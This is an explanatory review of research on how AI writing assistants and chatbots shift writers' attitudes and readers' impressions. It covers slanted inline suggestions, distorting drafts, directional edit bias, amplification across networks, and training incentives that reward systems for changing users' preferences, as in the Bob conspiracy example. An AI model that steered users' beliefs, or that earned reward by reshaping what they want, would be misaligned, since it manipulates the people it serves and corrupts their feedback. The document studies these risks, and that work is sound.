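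Self-perception theory also predicts more change among people who had no clear view to begin with. Greenwald (1975) describes how other researchers tried to use this to test the theory against dissonance theory, by having people first think about their original opinion. Dissonance theory predicts that this leads to more change, because the contradiction is more obvious. Self-perception theory predicts less, because someone who already knows what she thinks doesn't have to infer it. Greenwald doubted that such tests could clearly distinguish the two theories. A dissonance theorist could also explain less change, for instance by saying that an opinion someone has just thought about is harder to give up, so she reduces the discomfort in some other way.

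### Looking for arguments on one side

In experiments from the 1950s that Festinger and Carlsmith summarise, Janis and King asked people to argue for a view they disagreed with. People who improvised a speech moved further towards that view than people who only listened to one or who read out a prepared text and concentrated on the delivery. Janis and King thought the speakers convinced themselves by rehearsing the position and thinking up new arguments for it. Psychologists later called this biased scanning, because a person preparing such a speech searches her memory only for reasons on one side.

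Festinger and Carlsmith considered whether this could explain their own result, since the students paid $1 might have tried harder. They recorded the conversations and had two people who didn't know what each student was paid rate how enthusiastic and persuasive the student was. The students paid $20 scored slightly higher, so effort did not explain why the others changed more. But the experiment had only 20 students in each group. The replication suggests that the effect of a weak excuse is unreliable. If so, biased scanning only has to explain why arguing for a position changes attitudes at all, which it does well. Vaidis and colleagues consider such self-persuasion plausible and say that their experiment can't rule it out.

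A writing assistant could bias the search just by suggesting where to look, even if it never persuaded the writer by argument. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed had written with an assistant critical of social media and recalled, "I started thinking less about the pros". Their analysis of the 2023 logs shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in the posts people wrote with it. People typed about half of the text on those topics themselves. For each suggestion they saw on a topic, writers added about two more words of their own on it.

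The last figure probably overstates the assistant's influence, since someone who has already started writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between the two assistants doesn't have this problem, because people were assigned to them at random. It also shows that people wrote more about staying in touch with others around the world when they had the favourable assistant, and more about bullying and loneliness when they had the critical one.

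People who read out a prepared speech changed their views less than people who improvised. Biased scanning therefore also implies that a writer who keeps accepting the assistant's suggestions until the post is finished should change their views less than one who takes a single idea from the assistant and develops it.

### Remembering the message instead of the facts

In a 1978 experiment by Higgins and Rholes, people read an ambiguous description of a man and then wrote about him for a reader they believed either liked or disliked him. They slanted their messages to suit the reader. Later, their own impressions of the man and their memories of the description had shifted towards what they had written. People who read the description but never wrote the message did not show this shift. Psychologists call the effect "saying is believing".

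Co-writing may affect a writer's beliefs more as time passes. A writer who has just finished a post can still remember the considerations she left out, but after a few weeks she may remember mainly the post. Higgins and Rholes found that the effect was stronger after about two weeks than on the same day, whereas an effect that depended on having a few arguments fresh in mind should fade. The social media experiment surveyed participants too early to show whether its effect grew or faded. Participants did misremember their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's side. This fits the idea that the post had begun to replace the memory, but it would also fit most other explanations. In Higgins and Rholes's experiment, unlike in co-writing, the slant came from the reader's known opinion. Someone may be less inclined to treat a text as her own summary of the matter if the slant came from software.

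### From composing to evaluating

These theories all come from experiments in which people produced their own words. But with inline suggestions, much of the writer's work is reading. Bhat and colleagues call the result reactive writing, in which the writer moves from asking what she thinks about a subject to asking whether she agrees with a suggestion.

They describe the process in three stages. A suggestion captures the writer's attention, often before she has finished her own thought. She then decides whether to include it, mainly by whether she agrees with it, or at least doesn't disagree. Finally, she makes it her own by changing the wording or adding an example from her life. One interviewee accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people and then wrote about a personal experience because "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it". A writer who does this supplies her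 own evidence for a claim that came from the model, much as Janis and King's speakers did.

The assistant supplied about 31 percent of the average post but saved writers only about 20 seconds. From the logs, Bhat and colleagues estimate that writers spent about 40 seconds per session evaluating suggestions. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session, and based on the pauses of people who wrote alone, they would have been visible for about 72 seconds anyway. The estimate is conservative, because writers with an assistant may also have been reading suggestions during pauses when they would otherwise have been thinking.

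Agreeing with early suggestions can also make people less careful with later ones. One interviewee read every suggestion in full until about the fourth sentence, began to trust the assistant, and then "started hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence". But three of the 19 interviewees found the assistant intrusive throughout, mostly because its views or style differed from theirs. If early agreement lowers scrutiny, an assistant that began with uncontroversial sentences and took a side only later should influence people more than one that was partisan from the start. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a few people's recollections aren't enough to establish how often early agreement lowers scrutiny.

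### New information and apparent expertise

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contained good arguments. Experiments with chatbots show how persuasive information can be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Conversations changed people's views 41 to 52 percent more than a static message from the same model did, and models that made more factual claims were more persuasive. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so the claims did not have to be right to persuade people.

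*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points. Chatbots that could not use facts and evidence were much less persuasive.

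A writing assistant's suggestion can make only one or two claims, whereas a chatbot can make dozens in a conversation. If information were all that mattered, one would expect chatbots to have much larger effects. The shift of nearly half a point on standardized testing is about 11 percent of the length of its five-point scale, similar to the shifts in Canada and Poland. But the conversations about economic policy that DiGiuseppe and Robison studied moved people by 30 percent of the scale, and views on candidates are probably harder to change than views on school tests. The topics differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive.

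A chatbot also addresses the user as "you", whereas an inline assistant writes in the user's voice, as "I". The mother with the two teenagers sees the claim that testing is fair as a possible ending to her own sentence. She considers whether she wants to end it that way, rather than whether to believe the claim, and may be less critical as a result.

The writer may also assume that the assistant knows what it is talking about. In the social media experiment, 84 percent of participants whose view the assistant supported said that it was knowledgeable and had expertise. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed thought the prose sounded like someone who had researched the subject, and so "kinda started believing in it". However, the assistant in these experiments was only a tool for finishing sentences, with no name or credentials, and Jakesch and colleagues found no sign in participants'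 comments that they felt obliged to go along with it.

### Comparing the explanations with the results

Dissonance fits the co-writing results least well. Participants whose views conflicted with the assistant's accepted fewer suggestions, so relatively few can have written much they disagreed with. Telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased should also have given them a good excuse for what they had written, yet it did not reduce the shift in their views.

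The same warnings count against deference, at least in a simple form, because people should trust a source less once they know it is biased. They also count somewhat against self-perception, since an observer who knew about the bias would treat the essay as weaker evidence of the writer's opinion. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions is also hard to explain by self-perception, because they had no borrowed sentences to draw conclusions from, although they may have written a more one-sided essay in their own words. This evidence is not decisive, because these people chose not to accept suggestions and so may have differed from the rest to begin with.

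Jakesch and colleagues give two arguments that information does not fully explain the effect. First, the assistant affected posts evenly from the first sentence onwards, whereas the effect of convincing arguments should have grown gradually. Second, most participants did not notice its influence. Neither argument is very strong. The first is based on the opinions expressed in the posts, and nobody measured attitudes sentence by sentence. As for the second, people can learn something from a source without noticing its slant. Reading a list of the same arguments had a weaker effect, which is better evidence, though some readers may have skimmed the list.

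Biased scanning accounts for more of these results than the other explanations do. It can explain why a list had less effect than suggestions during writing, why people who accepted no suggestions still changed their views, and why warnings did so little. A writer who knows that the assistant is biased may still go on to think about the topic it has raised. But Jakesch and colleagues report that the assistant strongly influenced participants who accepted suggestions often, and these people searched least for arguments of their own. They may have accepted more because they already agreed, or because the arguments had convinced them. Different writers may also change their minds for different reasons. Undecided writers might infer a view from their text, and hurried ones might trust the assistant.

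### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by giving people different parts of the co-writing experience. All participants would rate their support for standardized testing two weeks before the experiment. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of six groups.

| Group | What participants do | Main explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | Write a post without help | None (control group) |
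| Watching | Watch a replay of someone else's session and say whether they agree with each suggestion | New information |
| Topics only | Write every word themselves after seeing neutral prompts, such as "comparing schools", on topics that favour testing | Biased scanning |
| Signing | Read a finished post in favour of testing and choose whether to publish it under their own name | Self-perception and dissonance |
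| Trusted assistant | Write with a one-sided assistant that the researchers describe as highly knowledgeable | Deference |
| Doubtful assistant | Write with the same assistant after reading that it is an unreliable prototype | Deference |

If people who only watched changed their views as much as those who wrote with an assistant, information would be enough to explain the effect. If the prompts alone produced most of the shift, biased scanning would be the best explanation, because the prompts contain no arguments. The signing group produces no arguments, so if its members shifted more than the watchers, the cause would have to be putting their names to the text. The analysis should include those who refuse to sign. Earlier dissonance experiments often excluded participants who did not follow the instructions, which, as Vaidis and colleagues note, removes the people with the strongest views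 and makes the rest look easier to persuade. Comparing the two assistant groups would show how much the effect depends on trust.

A second survey two weeks later would help test saying-is-believing, which predicts that the shift will last or grow among those who wrote or signed a post and fade among those who only watched. The researchers could try to separate dissonance from self-perception by asking half of the signing group to think about their original opinion before reading the post, although Greenwald's doubts about such tests would apply here too.

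The experiment would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.1 between two groups. Adjusting for the earlier ratings could roughly halve that, to about 800 per group, or 4,800 people in all. The replication of the dissonance experiment recruited slightly more people than that, even though they had to come to a laboratory.

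## Do ordinary assistants change what writers say when nobody tells them to take a side?

Ordinary assistants do change what writers say, although nobody has yet tested whether they also change the writers' own attitudes. The Cornell researchers chose their assistants' slant, so they knew what it was. To find an ordinary assistant's slant, researchers have to compare what people write alone with a model's version of the same text. These comparisons show that AI drafts make writers sound more certain and more extreme, and that a model's edits often push many people's texts in the same direction.

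### How a writer comes across

In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 British adults gave their views on three political propositions each, drawn from a pool of 100 that favoured the left and the right equally often. For each proposition, a writer rated her agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a second paragraph from her rating, her bullet points or her paragraph. After any edits, she chose which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain her view to someone.

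Another 10,017 people read ten paragraphs each and rated them on 29 dimensions, such as the writer's position, confidence, mood and income. The main analysis leaves out the 16 percent of cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, because in real life they would probably not have used the AI version. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points (about a third of a standard deviation) more confident. They also seemed more optimistic (9.6 points) and less angry (3.7 points), and their paragraphs seemed much more informative (23.4 points).

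Supporters and opponents of a proposition both came across as firmer in their views, so the shift toward extreme positions has no political direction. Drafts like these could therefore make the two sides of a debate look further apart without changing the average opinion.

The changes were roughly half as large when the model received the writer's whole paragraph as when it received her rating or bullet points. Across the 20 dimensions that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had her bullet points. When it had her whole paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if the instruction was to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was to "rewrite" it. Extremity rose most when the model worked from bullet points, probably because a list of reasons doesn't show how strongly someone holds a view. A person at 60 and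 a person at 95 might both write "saves money" and "fairer to patients", and a model that turns these into confident prose will misrepresent the first person more than the second.

Writers could have corrected this, but they edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and fewer than 30 percent for every model and every kind of input. They also preferred the AI paragraph in 63 percent of cases, often because they felt it reflected their opinion better.

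If the AI version were more faithful to the writer's views, the word "distortion" would be misleading. Röttger and colleagues have some evidence that it isn't. Writers and readers answered some of the same questions about the writer, such as how confident she was, and their answers matched less well when AI had helped. A writer might still reply that the draft captured her position on the issue, which matters more to her than whether strangers can gauge her confidence. But she would probably not welcome all of the changes. When writers rated how acceptable various changes would be on a 100-point scale, they gave an average of 80.8 to AI making their writing seem clearer and only 35.0 to AI making their political stance seem more extreme. Pop-up warnings about such changes did not lead them to edit more, and a method that halved the added extremity also made the drafts less popular.

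The stakes were low, as in the Cornell experiments. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may write differently. However, all three changed readers' impressions by nearly the same amount on average, and no two significantly shifted any dimension in opposite directions.

### Whether readers trust and believe the text

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They took 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study. In each pair, the writer had composed one paragraph alone, and a model had drafted the other from the writer's bullet points. They chose the 200 pairs in which AI had changed readers' ratings most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

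In the first experiment, 802 readers received 20 pence for each paragraph they read and could send any part of it to the author. They believed the author would get three times that amount and decide how much to give back, so sending more meant trusting the author more. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. The difference was 2.49 pence where AI had changed the ratings most and 0.58 pence where it had changed them least.

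In the second experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.87 points among the pairs that had changed most and indistinguishable from zero among those that had changed least.

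Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come specifically from AI that distorts, not from AI assistance in general. Their design doesn't fully support this, because they did not randomly assign how much the AI changed a paragraph. The AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who seemed confident gained 2.6. So the most changed pairs probably include many poor human paragraphs, which almost any competent draft would beat. The measure of change also includes gains in clarity and informativeness, along with added extremity, and a clearer argument should be more persuasive. The experiments do establish that readers who don't know about the AI find its paragraphs more convincing and trust their supposed authors more. A writer who lets a model overstate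 her view may therefore persuade more people of the overstated version.

### Which way the edits lean

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models for directional bias, meaning edits that move everyone towards the same side rather than just making everyone more emphatic. The models improved Twitter posts on six topics and turned single-sentence arguments on eight topics into posts. They received ordinary instructions, such as "Make the following post more engaging", along with a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. Each model produced 15 versions of every text.

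To score the texts, the researchers used five programs that convert a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each topic, each program averaged the lists of the human texts labelled as supporting it and, separately, those labelled as opposing it. A new text scored close to 1 if it was more like the average supporting text and close to 0 if it was more like the average opposing one. The combined score from the five programs put about 87 percent of the human Twitter posts and 90 percent of the arguments on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the new version's score minus the original's. One post that said wanting to make the world better for everyone "makes me ugly" and ended with a feminist hashtag scored 0.70 in favour of feminism. Llama 3.1 turned it into a proud declaration about standing up for equality, which scored 0.97.

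Models from all five families showed such biases, mostly in similar directions. The edits favoured positions including gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and disfavoured others including atheism and the death penalty (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*).

The main analysis covers only edits that left a post on its original side, since few users would publish a post that contradicted their own view. But Tsirtsis and colleagues report how often an edit moved a post's score across the midpoint to the other side. The table compares Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, with GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model from OpenAI.

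| Topic of the post | Gemma: opposing posts that became supportive | Gemma: supportive posts that became opposing | Luna: opposing posts that became supportive | Luna: supportive posts that became opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
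| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Luna reversed far fewer posts, but it still reversed nearly one in five of those against feminism. Some reversals look like misreadings. One model apparently failed to detect the sarcasm in a post that mocked alarm about melting ice and had a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and rewrote it as a sincere warning with the hashtag "ClimateAction". Others are harder to excuse, such as when Llama 3.1 changed a hashtag that equated abortion with murder to "ProChoice". A user would notice that if she read the post at all, but she would be less likely to notice a change from 0.70 to 0.97, because the new version still takes her side.

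### Politics or good cheer

To test whether models edit texts towards their own politics, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement on each topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored the statements in the same way. The opinions that models stated were moderately correlated with the biases in their edits (r = 0.41), and accounted for about a sixth of the variation in bias (r² = 0.17). The models wrote favourable statements about atheism but edited posts against it. A questionnaire about a model's politics is therefore a poor guide to how the model will edit somebody else's text.

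Tone may explain part of the rest. Gemma's edits significantly favoured Hillary Clinton in posts about her and Donald Trump in posts about him. A model with a party preference would have helped one and hurt the other. The method can detect partisanship, because the two politicians' scores moved in opposite directions when the researchers added an instruction to support liberal or conservative views. Without that instruction, Gemma seems to have made posts about both politicians more positive, which fits the finding by Röttger and colleagues that AI made writers seem more optimistic and less angry.

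On most topics, enthusiastic posts are likely to be supportive and sneering posts hostile. Atheism could be the exception, because the warm and grateful posts about it come from believers. One believer wrote that Christ "became a slave to the cross", and a Gemma model added thanks for "the ultimate gift of freedom through His love", which moved the score further against atheism. If the model only made the tone warmer, the score exaggerates the change in the writer's position. Human judges could settle how much of the shift is a change of position, and Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend involving them. A preference for cheerfulness does not so easily explain why edits leaned towards gun control.

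Even a bias in tone can affect what a post says about an issue. Someone who opposes a policy is often angry about it or wants to ridicule it. If polishing removes more anger and ridicule than enthusiasm, opponents will lose more of what they meant to say than supporters will.

### Essays by people with a chatbot

AI made the British writers seem more extreme, but the American users studied by Abdulhai and colleagues became more neutral. In this study, 55 people could use a chatbot for their essay on money and happiness, and 45 wrote without one. The share of essays that took neither side was 69 percent higher among users who had the chatbot generate much of their text than among people who wrote alone. These heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with them as the others were. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*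 (2026), a version of the work with 50 users, also reports the loss of creativity and voice.

The two results can both be right. Röttger and colleagues gave the model the writer's position and asked it to express that position. The Americans could ask a chatbot about money and happiness without giving their own view, and a chatbot will often answer a contested question like that by presenting both sides. An assistant may therefore overstate a writer's opinion if the prompt includes it, but replace it with a balanced survey if the prompt doesn't. The Americans also chose how much to use the chatbot. Those who left most of the writing to it may have had no firm view about money, and so would have written more neutral essays anyway.

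To avoid this problem, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three recent models and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models made larger changes than the students and replaced far more of the vocabulary. Their changes also mostly went in the same direction, while the students' went in many. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, while students changed their use of any part of speech by less than about 5 percent. Many of the lost pronouns belonged to personal stories. If the mother from the first example had written that she supported testing because of her own teenagers' exams, an edit like this might have removed that reason but kept her support.

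Abdulhai and colleagues also report that models changed the meaning of text when asked only to correct grammar. In one essay, a student argued that the "perks" of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude reversed the first claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but dropped the "perhaps".

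The evidence on grammar edits is weaker than it sounds. The models were told to fix the grammar, but they also received the expert's comments, which called for better claims, evidence and reasoning, so their instructions conflicted. Without the comments, grammar edits shifted the meaning only about a third as much. The name "minimal edits" is also misleading, because the prompt for that condition, printed in the paper's appendix, tells the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Still, a writer who wants to keep her argument seems safer asking only for grammar corrections, without including other feedback, than asking for a better version.

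The same paper looks at reviews of research papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2026. The conference did not allow reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but a detection program flagged 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. For about 9,000 submissions that had one such review and one by a human, the average score was 4.43 out of 10 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. (The abstract gives the difference as a full point, which these averages do not support.) The AI reviews commented less on how clear and relevant the research was, and more on whether others could reproduce it. Reviewers who break the rules to save time may be more lenient to begin with, so AI may not have raised the scores. The study does suggest that people let a model's output determine what they praise and criticise, even when senior colleagues will see their names on the result.

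### Many writers, similar texts

When many people use similar assistants, their texts become more alike. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' ratings varied less between AI-assisted paragraphs than between human ones on 22 of 29 dimensions. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 because unsure writers gained the most confidence in readers' eyes, which made them harder to tell apart from convinced writers.

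Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found something similar in texts that contain little argument (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2024). They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, while others received short inline suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instructions about culture.

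The average Indian text and the average American text on the same topic scored 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time for texts written without AI suggestions and 83.5 percent for texts written with them. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent, not much better than guessing. An email about leave doesn't mention foods or film stars that would reveal the writer's country, so the suggestions must have affected phrasing and style as well as subject matter.

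The first food the assistant suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions and kept typing. No Indian who wrote without AI chose sushi as a favourite food, but it appeared in three essays written with the assistant, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. The effect on detail is clearer. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those with AI still chose Diwali and wrote nothing false about it, but they tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would suit a festival almost anywhere.

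Agarwal and colleagues attribute the change to the model's Western leanings, and they show that Indians' texts moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse. But part of that difference may be because the Indian participants relied more on the assistant, which supplied 53 percent of their text compared with 42 percent of the Americans'. Testing an assistant trained mainly on Indian English would help to separate the two explanations. If the model's leanings cause the change, that assistant should move the Americans' writing towards the Indians' style.

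For someone arguing a case, a loss of detail like this can matter as much as a change of side. Readers learn more from particulars, such as what happened at one school or in one family, than from a hundred posts that give the same three general reasons. The repetition would also make those reasons look more widely held than they are.

### How small edits might add up

If edits push many people's posts the same way, they could affect a whole community's opinion even when each edit is slight. Tsirtsis and colleagues explore this with a mathematical model of a social network, based on one that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone begins with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (for). In each round, people read one another's posts and form a new opinion:

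new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

The number λ measures how stubborn a person is. If λ is 1, she never changes her mind, and if it is 0, she adopts the average of what she reads. An AI system edits every post before others see it. If the writer's opinion is x, her edited post expresses m × x + (1 − m) × ν, where ν is the system's neutral point, the only opinion it doesn't change. The closer m is to 1, the less the edit changes the opinion she expresses.

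Suppose that m is 0.9, the neutral point is 0.7, everyone's stubbornness is 0.2, and the average opinion starts at 0.5. The first edited posts express an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, so the one-off bias is 0.02. After reading these posts, people hold an average opinion of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. When they write again, the AI raises the average of their posts to 0.534. The average opinion is 0.528 after the second round and 0.536 after the third. Each step is 72 percent as large as the one before, and the average settles at about 0.557. The total shift of 0.057 is nearly three times the one-off bias because each round of edits begins from opinions that earlier edits have already shifted.

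The final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)), which here is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9. If stubbornness, λ, were 0.5, the factor would be 0.91 and the network would slightly dampen the bias. With edits of this strength, the network amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.47. A value of 0.2 means that four-fifths of a person's opinion comes from the posts she reads, which is plausible for opinions about a new gadget but much less plausible for opinions about abortion.

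The formula also assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that the AI edits every post, and that people exert as much influence in total as they receive. The last assumption fails in a network with a few celebrities and many silent followers. Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in simulations on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users. They estimated the edits from Gemma's actual changes to posts and gave only some users the AI. When 60 percent of users had it, the shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

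That maximum is a ratio, so it can be high because the one-off bias is small, and it comes from the most favourable of many combinations of settings. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, however strong the edits. The simulated people also take every post at face value, and nothing outside the network, such as an election or a news story, affects them. No one has measured such a shift on a real platform. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a button for improving posts. It withdrew the button in 2026, although users can still paste their drafts into a chatbot. The researchers consider the risk serious enough to examine EU law, which they think does little to prevent it.

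The model may underestimate how much opinions shift, because simulated writers change their minds only by reading other people's posts and are unaffected by their own edited posts. If writing with an assistant also changes the writer's opinion, as it did in the Cornell experiments, both reading and writing would shift opinions.

### What the writers came to think

None of these studies shows whether an ordinary assistant changes writers' own views, because they measured texts and readers. Röttger and colleagues had writers rate their agreement with each proposition before the AI paragraph appeared, but report no rating afterwards. Abdulhai and colleagues asked participants about their satisfaction, their voice and their struggles with the essay, but did not measure their views on money and happiness before and after. Agarwal and colleagues analysed essays and keystrokes, and Tsirtsis and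 colleagues used tweets by people who took no part in the research.

We can't assume that attitudes follow the text. In the Cornell experiment on social media, a strongly slanted assistant affected attitudes less than half as much as it affected posts, and most edits by ordinary assistants are subtler. But the writers who said that the AI paragraph captured their opinion better than their own had endorsed an overstated version of their view, and self-perception theory predicts that some of them would afterwards hold that view more firmly.

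A second rating would be simple to add to the study by Röttger and colleagues, but it would need a comparison group that writes, rereads and edits a paragraph without seeing an AI version. The researchers would also need to look for two kinds of change. If writers' views drift towards the more extreme positions in their drafts, supporters will move up the scale and opponents will move down, so the group's average may not change. If the drift has a directional bias, both will move the same way.

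## Why might training reward an assistant for changing what its user wants?

The slants described so far came from researchers' instructions, training text or raters' preferences. Nobody in these cases rewarded an assistant for changing a writer's mind, but training can do so indirectly. If a system is rewarded whenever its user is satisfied, it can earn more reward either by giving her what she wants or by making her want something easier to supply, because the reward function scores both the same way.

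### From recommender systems to assistants

The argument began with recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the best way to maximise clicks is to make users more predictable, because it is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so such a system might push its users towards extremes. Even if this strategy would earn the most clicks, whether a real system finds it depends partly on how its developers train it.

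Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that changing the training method can change what a system learns to do, even when the reward stays the same. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the system's score, revealed if the system would tend to learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system actually does it. In one test, a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. A program trained only on the current round's reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these programs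 learned to cooperate.

The same method made users' interests shift faster and further in a simulated news recommender, where the researchers had assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see. A company could add a similar selection step without meaning to if it trained its assistant on single replies but kept releasing whichever version retained the most users.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a whole series of interactions with one that considered only the next choice. The simulated users' tastes could drift. The recommender trained on the whole series achieved more engagement (7.49 compared with 5.71), but its recommendations scored much lower when judged by users' original tastes (−0.08 compared with 1.99). Users had come to enjoy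 content that they would originally have found worthless. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a system would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real setting is like this.

### A model in which the user can change

Most theory about training assumes that the user has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model has a state s, which describes the outside world, such as the draft on the writer's screen, and a cognitive state θ, which covers everything about the user that affects how she judges the assistant, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. At each step the assistant takes an action a, such as suggesting a sentence. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the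 next cognitive state is θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the user would give the step in cognitive state θ.

A writer can give a suggestion a low score today and score the same suggestion highly next month. Her next cognitive state depends on what the assistant does, so its suggestions can change how she scores later ones.

To tell whether an assistant influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a policy that always does nothing. They use the term "natural evolution" for the probabilities of different sequences of the user's cognitive states under that policy. An assistant influences the user if it changes these probabilities, and a training objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the user. For a writing assistant, a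 sensible version of "doing nothing" is to let the writer compose the text alone, as the control groups in the Cornell experiments did.

This definition is broad enough to include accidental side effects and good influence, such as a tutor's. It also describes only the best possible policies, which real training may never reach.

### How influence can pay

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates each step at −100 if he sees them and 10 if the system does nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original outlook.

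Suppose training adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 + 100(H − 1), because only the first step annoys him.

| Number of steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, though his original self would have scored the ten steps at −1,000.

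Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a second story, in which an app can nudge a tired woman to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she is active she is glad of it and wants more. Most people would object less to this than to what happens to Bob. We can calculate from the numbers that training rewards influence, but not whether the influence is bad. The calculation also assumes that scores from a person's earlier and later selves are on the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

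### Current, final and initial preferences

The totals for Bob score each step by the preferences he has at that step. Recommender systems trained on clicks do something similar, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Scoring this way can reward influence that the user would reject in every state of mind. Suppose a user initially gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, she becomes easier to please and gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. She prefers to be left alone in both states. But over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while influencing her at every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

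People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to use the user's final preferences, but the assistant may have shaped those preferences. This objective rewards the assistant for converting Bob even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training on human feedback resembles this, since raters judge a response after reading it and may have been persuaded by it. Likewise, a writer who approves of a finished AI draft may have been persuaded by the draft.

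Training could instead score everything by the user's initial preferences, ignoring their later approval. One problem is lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences and he later has doubts, the system scores highest by pulling him back into the conspiracy theories. Similarly, a student might want forceful essays against nuclear power in September and later start to see merit in the other side. An assistant trained on her original preferences would still be rewarded for keeping the essays one-sided.

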